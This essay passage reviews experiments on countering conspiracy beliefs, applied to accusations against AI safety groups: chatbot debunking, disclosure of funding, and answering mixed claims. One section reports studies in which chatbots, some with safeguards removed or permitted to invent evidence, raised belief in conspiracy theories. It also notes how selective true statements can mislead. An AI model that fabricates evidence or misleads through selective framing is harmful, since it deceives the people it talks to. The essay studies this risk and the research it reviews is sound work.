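Biddlestone and colleagues tested replying to a conspiracy theory by saying that it is itself part of a plot, which they call "fighting fire with fire". In an experiment with 720 people, some participants read that the Russian, Chinese and Iranian governments had secretly coordinated to spread conspiracy theories about Covid-19 vaccines. The message made them more likely to believe in that plot, but no less likely to believe the vaccine theories. Advocates who reply that the accusations against them are a plot by the AI industry may therefore leave listeners believing in both plots. The evidence that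 influencers took money to attack "AI doomers" is worth publishing, but it doesn't answer a question about who funds METR.

### Conversations with a chatbot

The largest lasting effects come from chatbots. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and then had three rounds of conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which took about eight minutes. The researchers gave the model each person's belief and reasons, and instructed it to change the person's mind. A control group talked to the same model about something else, such as whether cats are better than dogs.

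Belief fell by about 20%. It fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted these participants again after ten days and after two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true.

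The model might have been just as persuasive in arguing against a real conspiracy. About one participant in 80 named a real one, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments, and these participants' belief did not clearly change. But there were too few of them to rule out a large change in either direction.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then investigated why the conversations work by changing one feature at a time. The table covers their first experiment, which had 1,290 participants.

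| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI keeps its answers short | 13.8 |
| Participants think of it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The AI informs people without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI uses no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts did clearly worse than the standard one, though the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points. Telling participants that the chatbot would try to persuade them did little to weaken its effect, whereas a similar warning had badly weakened prebunking. A likely reason is that the chatbot responds to each person's own evidence, and such a response is harder to dismiss than a general message.

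In a second experiment, one written message tailored to the participant had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation, which is encouraging for people who want to answer accusations themselves. The researchers suggest that a human with comparable evidence could do about as well. Few people know enough about every conspiracy theory to do this, but someone who works for an AI safety group should know who funds it.

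### Stories that are only days old

Most of these conspiracy theories were old, and people had already collected evidence against them. The accusations against Jacob Coxon appeared within days of his resignation, before anyone had much evidence either way. The closest comparison is *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). They ran one experiment with 472 people 3 to 11 days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and another with 1,042 people 6 to 8 days after the assassination of activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants suspected a conspiracy.

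Conversations with a chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points compared with a control group, roughly half the effect found in the 2024 experiments. They lowered belief by 5.6 points more than a fixed list of known facts did after the Trump shooting, and by 6.5 points more after Kirk's death, so the list alone had an effect of only about one point. After the Trump shooting, when almost nobody knew anything about the gunman, the chatbot relied less on evidence and more on pointing out how much was still unknown.

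Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had talked to the chatbot about the shooting were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life. But people who had discussed Kirk with it were no less suspicious than others about a church shooting that followed his death.

### Chatbots that argue for the plot

An AI model can also make people believe conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. Four of the researchers work at FAR.AI, which has a large grant from Coefficient Giving, so a critic of AI safety funding could fairly mention that too.

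In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version changed belief by almost as much in both directions. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11 points but raised it by only 4.6.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 after the researchers gave them permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. In all four experiments, a second conversation correcting the false claims more than reversed the increase in belief.

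The 4.6-point rise is probably the most relevant result for stories about AI safety. A model can mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive ones and leaving out context. Someone could do the same using only real grants, job histories and investments, and a fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find no errors.

### When the accused company makes the chatbot

A chatbot's statements are weak evidence about whether AI companies are plotting, because the accused companies include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. If Claude denies that Anthropic is staging its warnings, the denial deserves almost no weight, since a guilty company's chatbot would presumably say the same. But a chatbot can also cite a blog post from 2015 or a public grant record, which people can look up elsewhere.

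Studies disagree about how much the speaker matters. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no clear difference. However, only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI.

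*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference when the subject was Covid-19. Compared with a control group, belief fell by 7.9 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 when they thought they were talking to a person, such as a journalist. Participants also considered the AI less neutral. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have exaggerated the difference, though those people had started with similar beliefs. The study is also a useful check by a separate team, since Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on all the other chatbot experiments on conspiracy theories described here.

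*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) is the nearest test of a distrusted source. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning also showed Sam Altman with a politician from that party. It reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, from 1.20 points to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants who had read it wrote more and argued more, rather than losing interest in the conversation.

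Nearly three-quarters of the effect remained, but having a political lean is a much milder accusation than being part of the alleged plot. No published study appears to have tested a chatbot whose maker was accused of involvement in the plot. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that her team planned to test an AI that people see as hostile or untrustworthy. Until someone runs such a test, an advocate would do better to answer in person rather than through a chatbot, and link to the records.

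### Telling people about the money first

Public relations researchers use the term "stealing thunder" for revealing damaging information about oneself before anyone else does. In a typical experiment, participants all read the same bad news about an organisation, half of them from the organisation itself and half from another source, such as a newspaper. They then rate how much they trust the organisation.

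Disclosure often helps, but not always. *Softening the blow* (2014) found that disclosure made no difference to companies with a good reputation but considerably reduced the damage to others, because people found them more trustworthy. According to *An experimental study into the effects of self disclosure*, disclosure preserved trust when a brand had done something morally wrong, but gave no advantage when a product was faulty. Hidden funding is more like a moral failing than a faulty product, so that result favours disclosure by AI safety groups.

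*Weathering the crisis* (2016) is less encouraging. Disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them, but people know that a campaign group wants to persuade them. *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin's comparison of six pairs of real crises, suggests that the effect may also vary between countries.

Admitting a personal stake can increase trust. In *When research is me-search*, people trusted a fictional scientist 0.33 standard deviations more when she said her research topic affected her personally, but they did not clearly find her future results more credible. A personal connection is more sympathetic than a payment, so the result may not apply to disclosing grants.

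None of these experiments involved an AI safety group, so an estimate has to start from the likely costs. Suppose that disclosing a donor costs a group an amount of trust $c$, that exposure by someone else would cost it $e$, and that exposure has probability $p$. Disclosing is cheaper on average when

$$c<p\,e$$

If disclosure lowers trust by 2 points and exposure lowers it by 5, disclosure is the better choice whenever the chance of exposure is above 40%. Many of these groups' grants are already in public databases, so for them the chance is close to 100%.

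A useful disclosure would appear at the top of a report or press release rather than on a separate web page. It would name the largest donors and their share of the budget, and say whether any of them saw the text before publication. It would also say who arranged the interviews and who paid for that work. If a public relations firm booked Coxon's interviews, as Pirate Wires reported from unnamed sources, a sentence about it in his first thread would have left the publication much less to reveal.

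### Answering a mixed claim

If somebody says that AI safety is a billionaire's project to implant chips in us, it is better to divide the claim into parts than to deny all of it, because part of it is true.

| Part of the claim | Status | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Billionaires pay for much of the work on AI safety | Documented | Concede it |
| Some of these donors have backed or praised brain implants | Documented | Concede it |
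| Donors control what the advocates say | Disputed | Argue it |
| The purpose is to put chips in people | Unsupported | Correct it |

A short answer might read:

> Billionaires do pay for a lot of AI safety work. The biggest funder, Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Elon Musk, who owns the brain-implant company Neuralink, promised $10 million for safety research in 2015. It's fair to ask whether donors have too much influence, because they decide which groups can afford staff. But some of the best-known warnings came before this funding, and nobody has produced a document in which a donor tells a group what to conclude. There is no evidence that the aim is to put chips in people. Neuralink's implants require surgery, and the patients volunteered. The same names keep coming up because a few very rich people put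 money into many technologies.

The last sentence offers another explanation for the pattern. Offering one was among the features that seemed to help in Stasielowicz's analysis. Anyone who works for an AI safety group should start by saying so and naming the group's donors.

Nobody has tested this answer, and posting it unchanged under every hostile comment would probably achieve little. It is a fixed text, like the list of facts that moved people by about a point after the Trump and Kirk shootings. The tailored messages did far better because they addressed what each person had said. It would therefore be better to ask which part of the claim the person believes and why, and then answer only that part, for example by leaving out brain surgery when the person is worried about Moskovitz's grants.

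### What a bad answer can do

Very few writers have claimed that AI safety advocates want to implant chips, so a campaign to refute the claim would introduce many people to it. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis covering 6,878 people, found that corrections had large effects but that some misinformation persisted, especially when people had thought of reasons to believe it. This is fairly strong evidence against refuting an obscure rumour in front of a large audience. There is less evidence from real social media, and it comes mainly from cases such as the 5G hashtag that mocking tweets helped keep trending.

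There is less reason to fear that correcting believers will strengthen their belief. O’Mahony and colleagues found a few such cases, but the increases were only about 0.1 standard deviations. Stasielowicz still warned that a bad intervention can be worse than none.

Answering accusations can also make people cynical about everything, including true accusations. *True discernment or blind scepticism?* (O'Mahony, Murphy and Linehan, 2024) compared four interventions in two studies with 1,766 people to see whether they learned to judge conspiracy theories better or just to reject them all. O'Mahony recommends a method that reminds people not to dismiss an idea just because someone has called it a conspiracy theory. The method helped participants distinguish plausible theories from implausible ones, according to *Critical thinking training can reduce belief in conspiracy theories* (The Irish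 Times, 2025). This is good evidence that better judgement can be taught, but little evidence of how much cynicism an ordinary fact-check causes.

Dismissing fair criticism as a conspiracy theory leaves the critic's question unanswered. The case against doing so rests more on argument than on experiments. Stasielowicz advises institutions not to automatically dismiss discussions as conspiracy theories, and to document what the evidence does and doesn't support. The experiments do suggest that advocates would gain nothing by using the label "conspiracy theory", because it had no clear effect on belief in any of the three comparisons O'Mahony and colleagues found.
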